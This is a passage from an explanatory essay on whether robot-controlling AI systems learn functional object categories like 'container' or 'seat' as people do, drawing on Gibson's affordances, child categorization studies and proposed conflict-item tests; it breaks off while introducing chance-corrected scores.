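# Do embodied AI systems learn functional concepts that match human object categories?

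## What functional concepts are, and which AI systems are in question

A functional concept, such as "container" or "seat", groups objects by what they are for or what someone can do with them. Embodied AI systems, which control a robot's body, have to handle the same mugs, tools and chairs that people group in this way. A robot's ability to pick up these objects doesn't show whether the system internally groups them as people do.

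Four objects illustrate the problem: a ceramic mug, an empty tin can, a mug-shaped candle, and a brick. The candle has a handle and is solid wax up to the rim.

| Object | Looks like a mug | Holds a drink | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic mug | yes | yes | drinking |
| Empty tin can | no | yes | keeping food |
| Mug-shaped candle | yes | no | giving light |
| Brick | no | no | building |

If someone asks a household robot for something to drink from and the mug is dirty, a can will do. A robot that grouped objects by appearance would instead bring a candle that looks like the mug.

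### Affordance, function and category

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford" in a 1966 book. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, gives the best-known definition. The affordances of an environment are "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". Gibson included harms as well as benefits, so a knife affords both cutting and being cut. The standard example is a seat. A person can sit on a surface that is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high, whether it is a ledge or a couch, and whatever its colour or texture. Knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult, so no one could tell whether a surface was a seat by measuring the surface alone. Grasping also depends on the size of the body. A human hand can close on a five-inch cube but not on a ten-inch one.

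Gibson also held that an affordance does not change with a person's needs, so the mug affords drinking even to someone who is not thirsty.

This leaves it rather unclear what sort of thing an affordance is. Gibson called it neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like", and later ecological psychologists have disagreed about how to define it. Some, including Michael Turvey, treat an affordance as a disposition of the object, much as solubility is a disposition of salt. The philosopher Anthony Chemero argued in 2003 that it is a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. On his account, "affords drinking" is like "is taller than" in that it relates two things, and a change in either can make it false. The relational account suits robots well because affordances depend on the robot's body, and robots' bodies differ greatly. From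 here on, "affordance" means an action that an object makes possible for a particular body in a particular setting. The definition includes the setting because nobody can drink from a mug locked behind glass, although the mug itself is unchanged.

An object's function is what it is for, by design or by established use. A mug is designed for drinking and a food can for keeping food, but a can that has held toothbrushes for ten years has arguably acquired a second function. An object can keep its function after losing the matching affordance. For example, a mug with a hole in its base is still for drinking, though nobody can drink from it.

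Gibson's postbox example falls on the border between affordance and function by established use. Gibson wrote that a postbox lets people who write letters send them, provided that their community has a postal system. Gibson classed this as an affordance, and it is one under the relational definition, with the postal system as part of the setting. But a metal box with a slot would accept an envelope anywhere. It is a postbox only because of an arrangement among people, which a visitor from a place without mail could not discover by studying its shape. The postbox is therefore the clearest case in the chapter of function by established use.

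A category is a group of objects that belong together for some reason. Objects in an appearance-based category look alike, while those in a functional category serve the same use or allow the same action. Gibson was wary of categories and insisted that perceiving an affordance is different from classifying an object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and none of these excludes the others. Whether a brick and a mug belong together likewise depends on the purpose. Both can hold down a pile of papers on a windy day, but only the mug is something to drink from.

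The tin can shows how an object's affordances, function and category can differ. Its affordances include holding a drink, for a creature with hands and a mouth, and cutting a lip, if the opener left a ragged edge. Its function is to preserve food. Its category depends on the basis for grouping. It belongs with paint tins by appearance, with jam jars and milk cartons by designed use, and with the mug by the action it permits. All of these groupings are sensible, so an experimenter who asks where the can belongs without specifying a basis will have trouble interpreting the answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

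### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of the four objects and ask which would hold coffee. Developers train such models mostly on material from the web. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data of two Google models as captions, questions and answers about images, and documents in which pictures and text alternate.

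Inside the model, words and images take the form of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a word, with similar things placed close together. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, builds the idea up from simple counting:

1. Take a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, and pick out its thousand most common words.
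2. For any other word, find every place where it occurs and look at the five words before it and the five after.
3. Count how often each of the thousand common words turns up there. The counts form a list of a thousand numbers.

In Kennington's small example, "apricot" and "pineapple" both occur near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" occur near "data" and "function". The two fruits therefore get similar lists. If each list gives the coordinates of a point, the fruits lie close together and far from the other pair. Later methods replaced the counting with a network that learned much shorter lists, typically of a few hundred numbers, by guessing words from their neighbours. Related systems such as OpenAI's CLIP learn embeddings for images and texts in one shared space, so a picture of a mug can lie near the word "mug".

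One can only guess what such data might teach about the four objects. Captions pair an object's name with its appearance, so they should teach what objects look like. Written text should teach what objects are used for, since people write about sipping coffee from mugs and opening cans of soup. But people presumably write about the usual uses. Few have reason to record that an empty can would also hold coffee, or that a wax mug would not hold it.

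Kennington doubts that text can supply this kind of knowledge, arguing that people know what a chair is because they have seen chairs, sat in them, and felt the relief of sitting down after a long time standing. A model that learns only from text has none of this experience, and images add only a small part of it. This is true, but it settles little about whether a model can learn what objects are for. A person who had never sat down could still learn from books that chairs are for sitting, and Kennington accepts that text contains a good deal of useful information. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that information concerns use, and whether it extends to objects that nobody has written about.

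### Vision-language-action models

Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already been trained on a very large, general collection of data and training it further on a smaller collection closer to its intended job. For example, a vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that developers have fine-tuned on robot data so that it outputs movements.

The model then serves as the robot's policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into movement. In their survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of each possible short run of upcoming movements, Aₜ, given the input at moment t, oₜ. That input consists of camera images, the instruction, and the state of the robot's joints and gripper.

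Brohan and colleagues introduced the name "vision-language-action model" along with a system called RT-2. They divided the range of each motion into 256 steps, so a model that can already write text can describe one movement of the arm by writing eight whole numbers. Three of the numbers give the change in position, three give the change in rotation, one gives the opening of the gripper, and one signals whether the task is finished. Each training example contains a camera image, a question asking what the robot should do to carry out some task, and, as the answer, the numbers for the correct movement. When the system runs, the robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats between one and five times a second, depending on the size of the model.

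The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. Each recording carries a short instruction made of a verb, such as "pick" or "open", and the names of the objects involved. A recording labeled "pick mug" shows where to close the gripper and how to lift, but it contains nothing about drinking. Apart from the grip, a recording of picking up a brick would be much the same. A recording of a robot pouring water into the mug would be more informative. So in a system of this type, most knowledge of uses has to come from the web data, and the model has to retain it through fine-tuning. Brohan and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on web examples and robot data together, a procedure they call co-fine-tuning.

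Developers have since used more kinds of training data. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) describe the usual sequence as training on web data, then fine-tuning on demonstrations in which a person operates the robot remotely, and then, optionally, a stage in which the robot improves from its own attempts. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind introduced in November (Parada, 2026), is a current vision-language-action model. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of remotely operated robot data for Physical Intelligence's π₀, and 20,000 hours of first-person human video for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Such video looks promising for learning what objects are used for, because it can show people filling mugs and emptying cans. But He and Xu point out that web data records no forces or contact events, and that raw human video also lacks contact measurements. For example,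 a video of someone lifting a mug doesn't record how heavy the mug is or how hard the fingers press.

Some robots take their instructions from a vision-language model without any such conversion. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that plans a robot's steps and passes them to lower-level controllers, which may be vision-language-action models. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) applies Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to robot control. According to Kadam and Parsa, this model plans the task and then writes and runs the control code. In both arrangements, what the planning model represents about mugs and candles reaches the robot's arm as text or code.

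### Robots that learn from their own interactions

A robot can also learn about objects by pushing, lifting or tipping them, or by pouring something into them. In each trial, it takes an image of an object, acts on the object, and records what it did and what happened. After many trials, a learning program adjusts a model until the model can predict the result from the image and the action. Objects that react the same way to the same action can end up in one group, even if nobody has named the group.

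A robot that learns by trial and error has training data about actions from the start. When it pours water, its data show that the water stays in a can but runs off a candle, without any caption. Appearance matters only to the extent that it helps predict what will happen. But the robot can't learn conventions this way. Pushing and pouring won't reveal that the can once held soup, or that a letter dropped into a postbox gets delivered. The robot's physical limits also shape the data, since a robot without a mouth collects no records of drinking.

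Some systems use only this approach. The Dreamer systems, which He and Xu cite, learn to predict the consequences of actions from their own experience and use no web data. Systems that mix data sources are also common. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on fewer than 62 hours of robot interaction. A vision-language-action model that has gone through the optional last stage of training has also learned partly from its own attempts. It can be hard to tell from which data such a mixed system learned that a can holds water, unless the developers train a second version without one of the sources.

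### Reading a model's internal activity

A system may carry information about function that never shows up in its answers or movements. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a model's internal activity. When a network processes a photograph, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. Without changing the network, researchers collect these lists for many photographs that people have labelled, say as "holds liquid" or "does not". They then look for a single set of weights, w, and a constant, b, that make w·h + b positive for the first label and negative for the second. Finally, they test the same weights and constant on objects that were not used to fit them.

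The probe is deliberately weak. It can only add up numbers already in the network, so if it succeeds on new objects, that success is mostly due to the network. But if every liquid-holder in the photographs has a handle, the probe may be detecting handles instead of the ability to hold liquid. Testing it on a wax mug would expose the mistake. Information that a probe can read may also have no influence on what the robot does.

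### The exact question

The concepts at issue are functional categories of everyday manufactured objects that people pick up, fill, sit on or work with. Some of these categories are based on function and others on affordance. The two need separate treatment because the can shares an affordance with the mug but not its function. Having a concept here means grouping objects in a certain way and extending the group to new cases. The grouping would determine whether the robot brings the can or the candle, even if the robot understood nothing.

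The systems in question are vision-language models, vision-language-action models, and robots that learn from their own interactions. Their training data has little in common, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for all three.

Concept alignment is agreement between a system and people in how they group objects and extend those groups to new cases. A system may match one group of people but not another, since a seat for an adult may not work as a seat for a toddler, and a postbox means something only where there is mail. People also do not sort objects by function alone, so a system that grouped them strictly by use and ignored their appearance would fail to match people.

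## How people categorize objects: by function, shape and intended use

A common argument about machines and concepts has three premises:

1. People categorize artifacts, the objects that people make, by function.
2. Some artifacts look alike but have different functions, so a system that sorts by appearance will group some of them differently from people.
3. A system that groups artifacts differently from people has different concepts of them.

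If all three premises are true, a system that sorts by appearance lacks human concepts of artifacts. The mug-shaped candle establishes the second premise, and the third is roughly the definition of concept alignment, so the argument depends on the first. Psychologists have tested that premise for decades, and it is true of some people, in some tasks, for objects whose workings they understand.

### How children extend names

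In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name, and asked which other objects had the same name. The children mostly chose objects of the same shape, even when they were quite different in size or material. This tendency is called the shape bias. A child with a function bias would instead extend the name to objects that do the same job.

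The shape bias usually does no harm, since most spoons have a similar shape. But Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024) point out in *The nature of label-induced categories* that knives, wrenches, toothbrushes and pens are similar in shape and length, yet people treat them as four different kinds of object.

Young children can categorize objects by function if an adult makes the function obvious. Field, Allen and Lewis (2015), in *Are Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Initially Attuned to Object Function*, used a procedure published by Gil Diesendruck, Lori Markson and Paul Bloom in 2003. An experimenter shows the child a new object, calls it a "jop", explains that it was made for cutting playdough, and cuts some playdough with it. Of the next two objects, one has a different shape but also cuts playdough. The other has the same shape, but the experimenter explains that it was made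 for mopping up water, and mops some up. The child is then asked which of the two is also a jop. Diesendruck and colleagues found that three-year-olds chose the object with the same function.

Field and colleagues repeated the test four times with each of 45 typically developing children aged two to seven. They counted a child as biased if the child made the same kind of choice at least three times:

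- 53% of the children were biased towards function.
- 29% were biased towards shape.
- 18% chose each twice.

A child who guessed at random would have a 31% chance of ending up in the function group and the same chance of ending up in the shape group. The shape group is about that size, but the function group is larger, so the children did prefer function. However, the procedure strongly encourages this, because the experimenter demonstrates each function twice and tells children that the look-alike can't cut playdough. The results show that many young children can name things by function, but not that they would do so if nobody mentioned the function.

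The preference also differed between groups of children. Of 51 children with autism, 47% consistently chose the function match, compared with 25% of 28 children with other developmental disorders.

Researchers disagree about when children begin to categorize objects by function rather than shape. Field and colleagues list studies that put the change at two, three, four and six years of age, and one that puts it later still. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. According to Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, two- and three-year-olds go by function only when someone demonstrates and explains it or when they can handle the objects themselves. The paper also describes an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds still went by shape when it conflicted with function. Language matters too, since among the typically developing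 children in Field and colleagues' study, those who understood more words chose the function match more often. The change may not happen at any single age.

### Why shape comes first

Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues considered two explanations for the early preference for shape. Function might be too complex for infants, since it involves a person, an action, a tool and often a second object that the tool acts on. Alternatively, shape might be easier to perceive, because people can see it at a glance, whereas they can see a function only while someone is using the object.

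Researchers tried to teach 17-month-olds to name objects by function. Twelve infants came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with four sets of new objects for 12 minutes each time. In one set, two objects of different shapes and colours were both called "kivs", and both cut Play-Doh. The experimenter tried and failed to cut Play-Doh with a third object, which had the shape of one kiv and the colour of the other, and said it was not a kiv. Twelve other infants played with the same objects for the same time, without hearing their names or seeing what they did.

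Afterwards each infant saw a named object and chose among three others, one matching it in function, one in shape and one in colour. On the familiar objects, the trained infants chose the function match 57% of the time and the untrained infants 38%, compared with 33% expected by chance. With new objects, names and functions, the figures were 58% and 40%. The untrained infants' scores were not reliably above chance, even though the experimenter also showed them the functions during the test.

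The study was small, and even the trained infants made about four in ten choices by shape or colour. Still, the result on new objects is hard to explain if infants can't grasp function at all. It favours the explanation that shape comes first because it is easier to perceive than function. Function is even harder to perceive for a model that learns from still photographs, since they rarely show an object in use.

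Infants also do not need a shared appearance to form a category. Pomiechowska and colleagues taught nine-month-olds one made-up name for three objects and another for a fourth. The four objects had no visual features in common. The infants then saw pictures of all four equally often while the researchers recorded their brain activity, so the three-object category appeared 75% of the time and the other category 25%. The infants' brains responded more strongly to the rarer category, which would have been rarer to them only if they had grouped the other three objects together. The experiment did not involve function, but it shows that a shared name can lead infants to group objects that look nothing alike, and many functional categories have a shared name.

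### Grouping without a prompt

By the age of seven, children know a lot about what tools are for, but they don't always sort tools by function. Gruber, Frick and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees*, tested 63 French schoolchildren aged seven to eleven. An experimenter opened a box with a hammer and with a pizza slicer, but only touched the box with a stick and with a wedge. The children then played a matching game. On most trials, one of the two choices was identical to the sample. On the 16 trials where neither was, a child matching by function would have paired the hammer with the slicer and the stick with the wedge.

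Seven-year-olds made the functional match 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the two oldest groups did so about 67% of the time. When the experimenter asked what rule they had followed, about 40% of the children described one based on function, and only one of these was under eight. Few children described a rule based on appearance, and many didn't mention the odd trials at all. The task was strange, since a hammer and a pizza slicer have little in common except that both opened this particular box. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people who know what objects do will group them by function.

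Adults seem to think of an object's function more readily than children do. In *The Development of Object Function and Manipulation Knowledge*, Collette, Bonnotte and colleagues (2016) showed people a drawing for 90 milliseconds and then timed how long they took to name a second one. Adults named an object, such as a knife, 43 milliseconds faster when the first drawing showed something with the same function, such as scissors, than when it showed something unrelated. Most of this advantage remained when the unrelated object looked similar to the second one, so appearance doesn't explain most of the effect. Children aged eight to ten showed no reliable advantage.

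Collette and colleagues separate knowing what an object is for from knowing how to handle it. A key and a screwdriver have different functions, but people grip and turn both in much the same way. AI systems mostly learn handling from robot recordings such as "pick mug".

### Is function the core of the concept?

Many psychologists in the 1980s thought that a concept has two parts: a loose set of typical features, which people use for quick recognition, and a core that determines whether something really belongs to the category. For artifacts, function was the obvious candidate for the core. Lance Rips found that people tend to call an umbrella-shaped object a lampshade if they learn that someone manufactured it as a lampshade.

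Malt and Johnson tested this idea in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989; longer version published in 1992). If function is the core, an object should belong to a category exactly when it has the right function. They wrote short descriptions of objects from 12 everyday categories and asked people to rate membership from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 for "can't decide".

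One experiment changed an object's usual appearance but kept its function. For example, people read about a rubber garment with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, worn over a shirt for extra warmth, and judged whether it was a sweater. The other experiment changed the function instead. People judged whether a wedge-shaped object with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides was a boat if it was used as an offshore prison, or if it collected marine samples fully automatically with no one allowed aboard.

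| Appearance | Function | Mean rating | Categories rated above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 6.5 to 6.6 | – |
| Usual | Related to the usual one | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Usual | Bizarre | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Usual | Explicitly unable to serve the usual one | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.35 | 7 of 12 |

People on average rejected five of the 12 objects that had the right function and accepted seven of the 12 that explicitly lacked it, so having that function was neither sufficient nor necessary for category membership.

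A defender of the core theory could say that Malt and Johnson defined the functions too narrowly. If a boat is for carrying anything over water, for example, the sample collector qualifies. Malt and Johnson reply that such a broad function would also fit rafts and life preservers, so it wouldn't distinguish boats from them. This seems right, but their conclusion is stronger than their ratings support. Objects that lacked the usual function had a mean rating of 4.14, very close to "can't decide", so people were on average unsure about these objects rather than happy to accept them. Removing the usual function lowered the ratings by 2.4 points, and removing the usual appearance lowered them by 2.2. The sizes of the two changes can't be measured on a common scale, but the simplest reading is that appearance and function both matter and neither alone determines the category.

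### The maker's intention

Another proposal is that people categorize an artifact by what its maker intended. Kelemen and Carey (2007) call this the design stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In their version, a designer creates an object to fulfil some function, and that intended function explains how the object looks, what it can be used for and what kind of thing it is. A tin can that now holds toothbrushes is still a food can, because someone made it to hold food.

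Adi Matan and Susan Carey (2001) tested whether people categorize an object by its intended or its current use. They described an object made for one purpose, such as making tea, but now used by someone else for another, such as watering flowers, and asked whether it was a teapot or a watering can. Adults and six-year-olds mostly answered according to the original purpose, while four-year-olds did not do so consistently. Younger children still seem to have some sense of design. In *Was It Designed To Do That?*, Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008) told preschoolers either a plausible function for an artifact or one it could serve but was unlikely to have been designed for. Children who heard the implausible function were less satisfied and kept asking what the object was for.

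But knowledge of design may not be the reason children choose function over shape. Truxaw and colleagues (2006) found that it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Children also extended names by function when they heard only about an object's current or possible use, especially if the experimenter stressed the function while introducing the objects to choose from. In Diesendruck's procedure, children always learn about the design and the use together, so it can't show which one affects their choice.

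Malt and Johnson's boats are a problem for Kelemen and Carey too. The descriptions stated what each object was made for, so if intended function determined the category, people should have firmly rejected a vessel made as a prison. Bloom's version of the theory, in *Intention, history, and artifact concepts* (1996), explains the result better. For Bloom, a boat is something that somebody successfully made with the intention that it be a boat. Appearance and use are both evidence of that intention. A sail, an anchor and wooden sides are good evidence that the builder meant to make a boat, even one to be used as a prison. But this version is harder to test, since almost any effect of appearance can count as a clue to intention. It also explains membership in terms of an intention to make a boat, so the maker must already have the concept of a boat.

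### History, structure and use together

The HIPE theory of Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman combines the other accounts in a causal chain. An object's design history helps explain its physical structure, and a user's goal helps explain what the user does with the object. The structure and the action together produce the result. If someone pours coffee into a mug, the coffee stays there because the mug is hollow and watertight and the person held it upright. The potter's intentions affect this result only through the mug's structure.

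This gives a definite prediction. Once people know enough about the structure and the action, history and goals should make no further difference to their judgement of whether the object works:

P(result | structure, action, history, goal) = P(result | structure, action)

When an object's structure is unclear, people should rely on its history instead. Someone who can't see inside a closed flask can reasonably assume that it holds liquid, because flasks are made for that purpose.

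Chaigneau and colleagues tested the theory with short stories that gave an object's history and structure, a user's goal, and what the user did. In one experiment they spoiled one of these four elements at a time, and each change lowered people's ratings of how well the object served its function. The effect of history seems to conflict with the equation above, but the theory explains that people use history to fill in the gaps because a written story rarely describes an object completely. A later series of seven experiments supported the theory's predictions.

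If function is a causal system of this kind, people can use it only when they understand the system. *The Role of Function in Categories* reports that when people did not understand how an object achieved its function, function counted for less in how they classified and named the object and in what they inferred about it. So an adult faced with an unfamiliar machine may well rely on its appearance, much as a two-year-old does with a jop.

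HIPE is most convincing as an account of how people judge whether an object will do a job. It is less clear that it explains how people name objects, since they don't call a watertight can a mug even though it holds coffee equally well.

### Some awkward objects

The difference between judging names and judging uses helps with cases that seem to set the theories against one another.

People can no longer sit on a chair with two missing legs, but they still call it a broken chair. Bloom's theory explains the name, because someone set out to make a chair and succeeded. HIPE explains why nobody should sit on it. A robot that has learned the human concept should call the object a chair but not bring it to a guest. An experimenter who scores only one of these responses could easily mark a correct system wrong.

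A toy hammer is harder to classify. It has the shape of a hammer, but its maker intended it for play, so on Kelemen and Carey's account it is a toy. A wooden one may still drive a peg into soft ground, while a foam one will not. People would probably call either one a hammer in a playroom but not on a building site. Malt and Johnson mention earlier findings that people accept qualifications such as "loosely speaking" more readily for artifacts than for natural kinds, such as tigers or gold. When an artifact is hard to classify, people are also more willing to say that you can call it what you like. Such objects may have no settled human category for an AI system to match.

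Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues use slippers that look like rabbits as an example of misleading shape. The maker intended them to be slippers, people wear them as slippers, and they work as slippers, so they count as slippers under every theory that gives weight to function or intention. They are therefore much more useful for testing a machine than the toy hammer.

Other categories exist only because someone has a goal. In 1983 Barsalou described ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a burning house. A cat, a passport, a laptop and a photo album have no shape, function or maker in common. They belong together because they are valuable, hard to replace and small enough to carry. Barsalou found that people treat some members of such categories as better examples than others, just as they do with furniture or birds. But the categories are not well established in memory, and a list of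 members may look random to someone who doesn't know the goal. If "function" means what an object is for, the first premise of the argument is false for these categories. Membership depends on the person's goal, which a robot can't work out from the objects alone.

### What happens when only function counts

It is possible to take the functional part of people's knowledge by itself and see what categories it produces. Dilkina and Lambon Ralph (2013), in *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities*, did this for 52 familiar things, including animals, fruit, vegetables, vehicles and tools. They started from existing lists of features that volunteers had written down for each thing, such as "has wheels" or "used for cutting". They sorted the features into types and analysed each type separately:

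1. Each thing gets a row of ones and zeros, one for every feature it has and zero for every feature it lacks.
2. The distance between two things is the square root of the number of features on which they differ.
3. A program joins the closest things into small groups, then joins those into larger ones, which produces a tree.

Perceptual features produced a deep tree of categories, in which birds formed a group inside the animals and the animals were separate from almost everything else. Functional features produced a much flatter tree, with fewer groups inside other groups. In one set of features, horses shared a group with camels, elephants and bicycles because people ride all of them, while chickens, ducks and cows joined fruit and vegetables as food.

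Dilkina and Lambon Ralph also compared each set of distances with a standard classification into animals, artifacts, and fruit and vegetables, with birds and vehicles as subgroups. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.60 for perceptual features. For functional features they were at most about 0.3, and close to zero in the one list that the researchers had not edited to fill in missing features. Dilkina and Lambon Ralph cite a study of 130 early-learned nouns by Thomas Hills and colleagues, which also found smaller clusters for functional features than for perceptual ones.

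The flatness may come partly from the way people list features. In one data set, volunteers gave about 12 sensory features for each thing and only about six functional ones, which leaves less chance for groups to form inside other groups. The standard classification also follows biology for many of the items, so it was likely to favour features such as beaks and fur. The difference was smaller for tools, where screwdrivers, hammers and axes tended to group together by either type of feature.

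Even with these reservations, the result counts against the simple claim that people group things by function alone. If they did, they would put horses with bicycles, which they rarely do in ordinary life. However, a machine could group tools just as people do by looking only at handles and blades, so matching human categories does not by itself show that it has learned what the tools are for.

### Functional fixedness

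People also make mistakes about function. The best known is functional fixedness, in which knowing an object's usual use makes it harder to notice others. The psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated it with a problem, published in English in 1945, in which people must fix a candle upright to a wall or door using a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this much harder if the box is full when they first see it. When Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, 41% of people given full boxes solved the problem, compared with 86% of those given empty ones.

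Young children may be free of this error. In 2000 Tim German and Margaret Defeyter gave children a problem in which they needed a box to stand on top of other objects as part of a tower. Six- and seven-year-olds were slower to think of the box if they had first seen it used as a container, but five-year-olds were not. The older children's greater knowledge of artifacts made them slower to see another use for the box. This fits with a change that Gruber and colleagues describe in their summary of earlier work. Five-year-olds tend to think an object is for whatever a user wants to do with it, while seven-year-olds think it is for its usual or intended use.

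Most people in Adamson's full-box group did not think to stand the candle on the tack box, but a machine need not copy this failure. If a robot used the box that way, those people would presumably agree at once that the solution works. People's first answers about what an object can do may be wrong, so a test that counts every disagreement against the machine would penalize some correct answers. Names and established uses, however, depend on what people generally accept, so if everyone calls the object on the wall a tack box, it is a tack box even with a candle standing on it.

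## What it means for concepts to match, and how to test it

A robot and a person can give the same uses for an object, treat the same objects as alike, choose the same object for a job, or handle an object in the same way. A system can pass a test of any one of these and fail tests of the others, so anyone who claims that a robot's concepts match human ones needs to say which kind of match they mean.

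Shared words and similar internal representations are not enough to show that an AI system's concepts match people's. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) calls for AI systems to understand the world through the same concepts people use. It gives the example of an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Rane and colleagues accept such agreement as a clue, but a model could organize objects internally much as people do and still not use that organization as people would.

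### Four kinds of match

The mug, can, candle and brick serve as a small test of each kind. The last column is a guess at what most adults would do.

| Kind of match | Test | Likely human response |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uses | Ask what each object is for | The mug is for drinking, the candle for light |
| Similarity structure | Ask how alike each pair of objects is | The candle is very like the mug, the brick is not |
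| Choice for a goal | Ask for something to drink from when the mug is dirty | Pick the can |
| Movement | Ask for a drink of water to be poured | Pour into the can, not over the candle |

A model that has read a lot about candles can state their use correctly and still fail to apply that knowledge. For example, when shown a photograph of the wax mug, it may offer the mug to someone who wants a drink. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of gap for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven language models, all since superseded, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged more than a quarter of the examples in yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce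 or edit an example.

A person who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways, and a good exam question catches most of them. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same question may miss their mistakes. A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

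Similarity structure takes more work to measure. Muttenthaler and colleagues divide such a study into five parts, which for the four objects might be:

1. The data: photographs of the mug, can, candle and brick.
2. The systems: a group of people and a model.
3. The measurements: people's similarity ratings and the model's internal activity.
4. The embeddings: one for each object, from which the experimenter gets a distance for each of the six pairs.
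5. The alignment function: a formula, such as a correlation, that compares the two sets of six distances.

Other experiments ask people to pick the odd one out of three objects instead of rating similarity. With either method, a model can score highly and still choose the wrong object for a task. Suppose people rate the candle as more like the mug than the can is, because it has a handle and the right shape. A model with the same distances between objects would match their ratings perfectly. But a person who wants a drink ignores the general resemblance and takes the can, while a model that always picks the object nearest to the mug brings the candle.

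Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that two very different sorting programs can produce exactly the same output. Likewise, two systems that both choose the can may represent it quite differently.

The experimenter has to state the goal, because a choice depends on what someone wants as well as on how they understand the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that Alice doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who overlooks this will conclude that she prefers fast food. Similarly, a robot that fetches the candle without being told why anyone wants a mug-like object may not have made a mistake.

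Success in movement does not imply success in the other three, or vice versa. A planning model may choose the can, but the policy that carries out the plan may then hold it upside down under the tap. A robot that has learned only by pouring may use the can properly every time but be unable to say what it is for. Some experimenters reduce the need for skilled movement by having the robot place a cube to answer a question, which tests what the policy has retained without requiring it to pour.

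Children have these gaps too. As the test with the hammer and the pizza slicer showed, they don't always sort tools by function, even when they know what the tools are for.

It is also unclear how complete a match needs to be. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that agents who interact need to settle only the differences that affect the interaction. If a robot only fetches drinks, it hardly matters whether it represents the brick as closer to the can or to the candle. This is sensible for a robot with one job, but a household robot gets new requests, and the brick's weight starts to matter when someone wants a paperweight.

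### Conflict items

An object's appearance usually predicts its function. Something that looks like a mug, for example, can usually hold a drink. A system can therefore score well on a test made from ordinary photographs by using appearance alone.

Imagine a test with 100 objects that asks of each whether it would hold a drink. Appearance and function point to the same answer for 90 of them. The other ten are conflict items, such as wax mugs and empty cans, where appearance points to one answer and function to another. Compare two systems:

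| System | 90 ordinary items | 10 conflict items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes only by looks | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Goes by function, but slips on one item in ten | 81 | 9 | 90 |

The totals are identical, and only the ten conflict items show which system has the functional category. Someone who guessed would get about five of the ten right, so a system that gets none right is following the wrong rule rather than guessing.

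A good test needs both types of conflict item. If it contained wax mugs but no cans, a system could pass by rejecting everything that looks like a mug. It also needs ordinary items, or a system could pass by judging each object by its looks and then giving the opposite answer. The experimenter should report scores for conflict items and ordinary items separately. Of the original four objects, the can and the candle are conflict items, so a system that goes by looks would get a combined score of two out of four, the same as the average score from guessing.

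Even then, a model may rely on a visual clue that the experimenter overlooked. A model that rejects anything with a wick gets the candle right for a poor reason, and it will fail on a mug full of set plaster. A model that detects that the wax comes up to the rim also relies on appearance, but it uses the part of the structure that prevents the object from holding coffee. A varied set of conflict items is the best way to tell whether a model relies on overall resemblance or on the structure that makes a use possible.

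A robot policy can also learn to choose actions from the scene alone. If every training recording in a certain kitchen shows the arm lifting the mug, the policy can learn to lift the mug without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy given camera images but no instructions reproduced the training movements with an error of 0.13, not much worse than the 0.08 of a policy given both. In simulated scenes that looked different from the training data, the policy without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time.

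*LangGap* (2026) blocks this shortcut by giving several instructions for the same starting scene. With k instructions, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time. An experimenter could put the four objects on a table and ask, on separate trials, for something to drink from, something that gives light and something to build with. A policy that always reached for the same object would score no more than a third.

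### Scores that allow for chance and disagreement

A score of 70% means little without knowing what guessing would achieve and how well people do. The chance-corrected score takes account of both:

score = (model − chance) / (human − chance)

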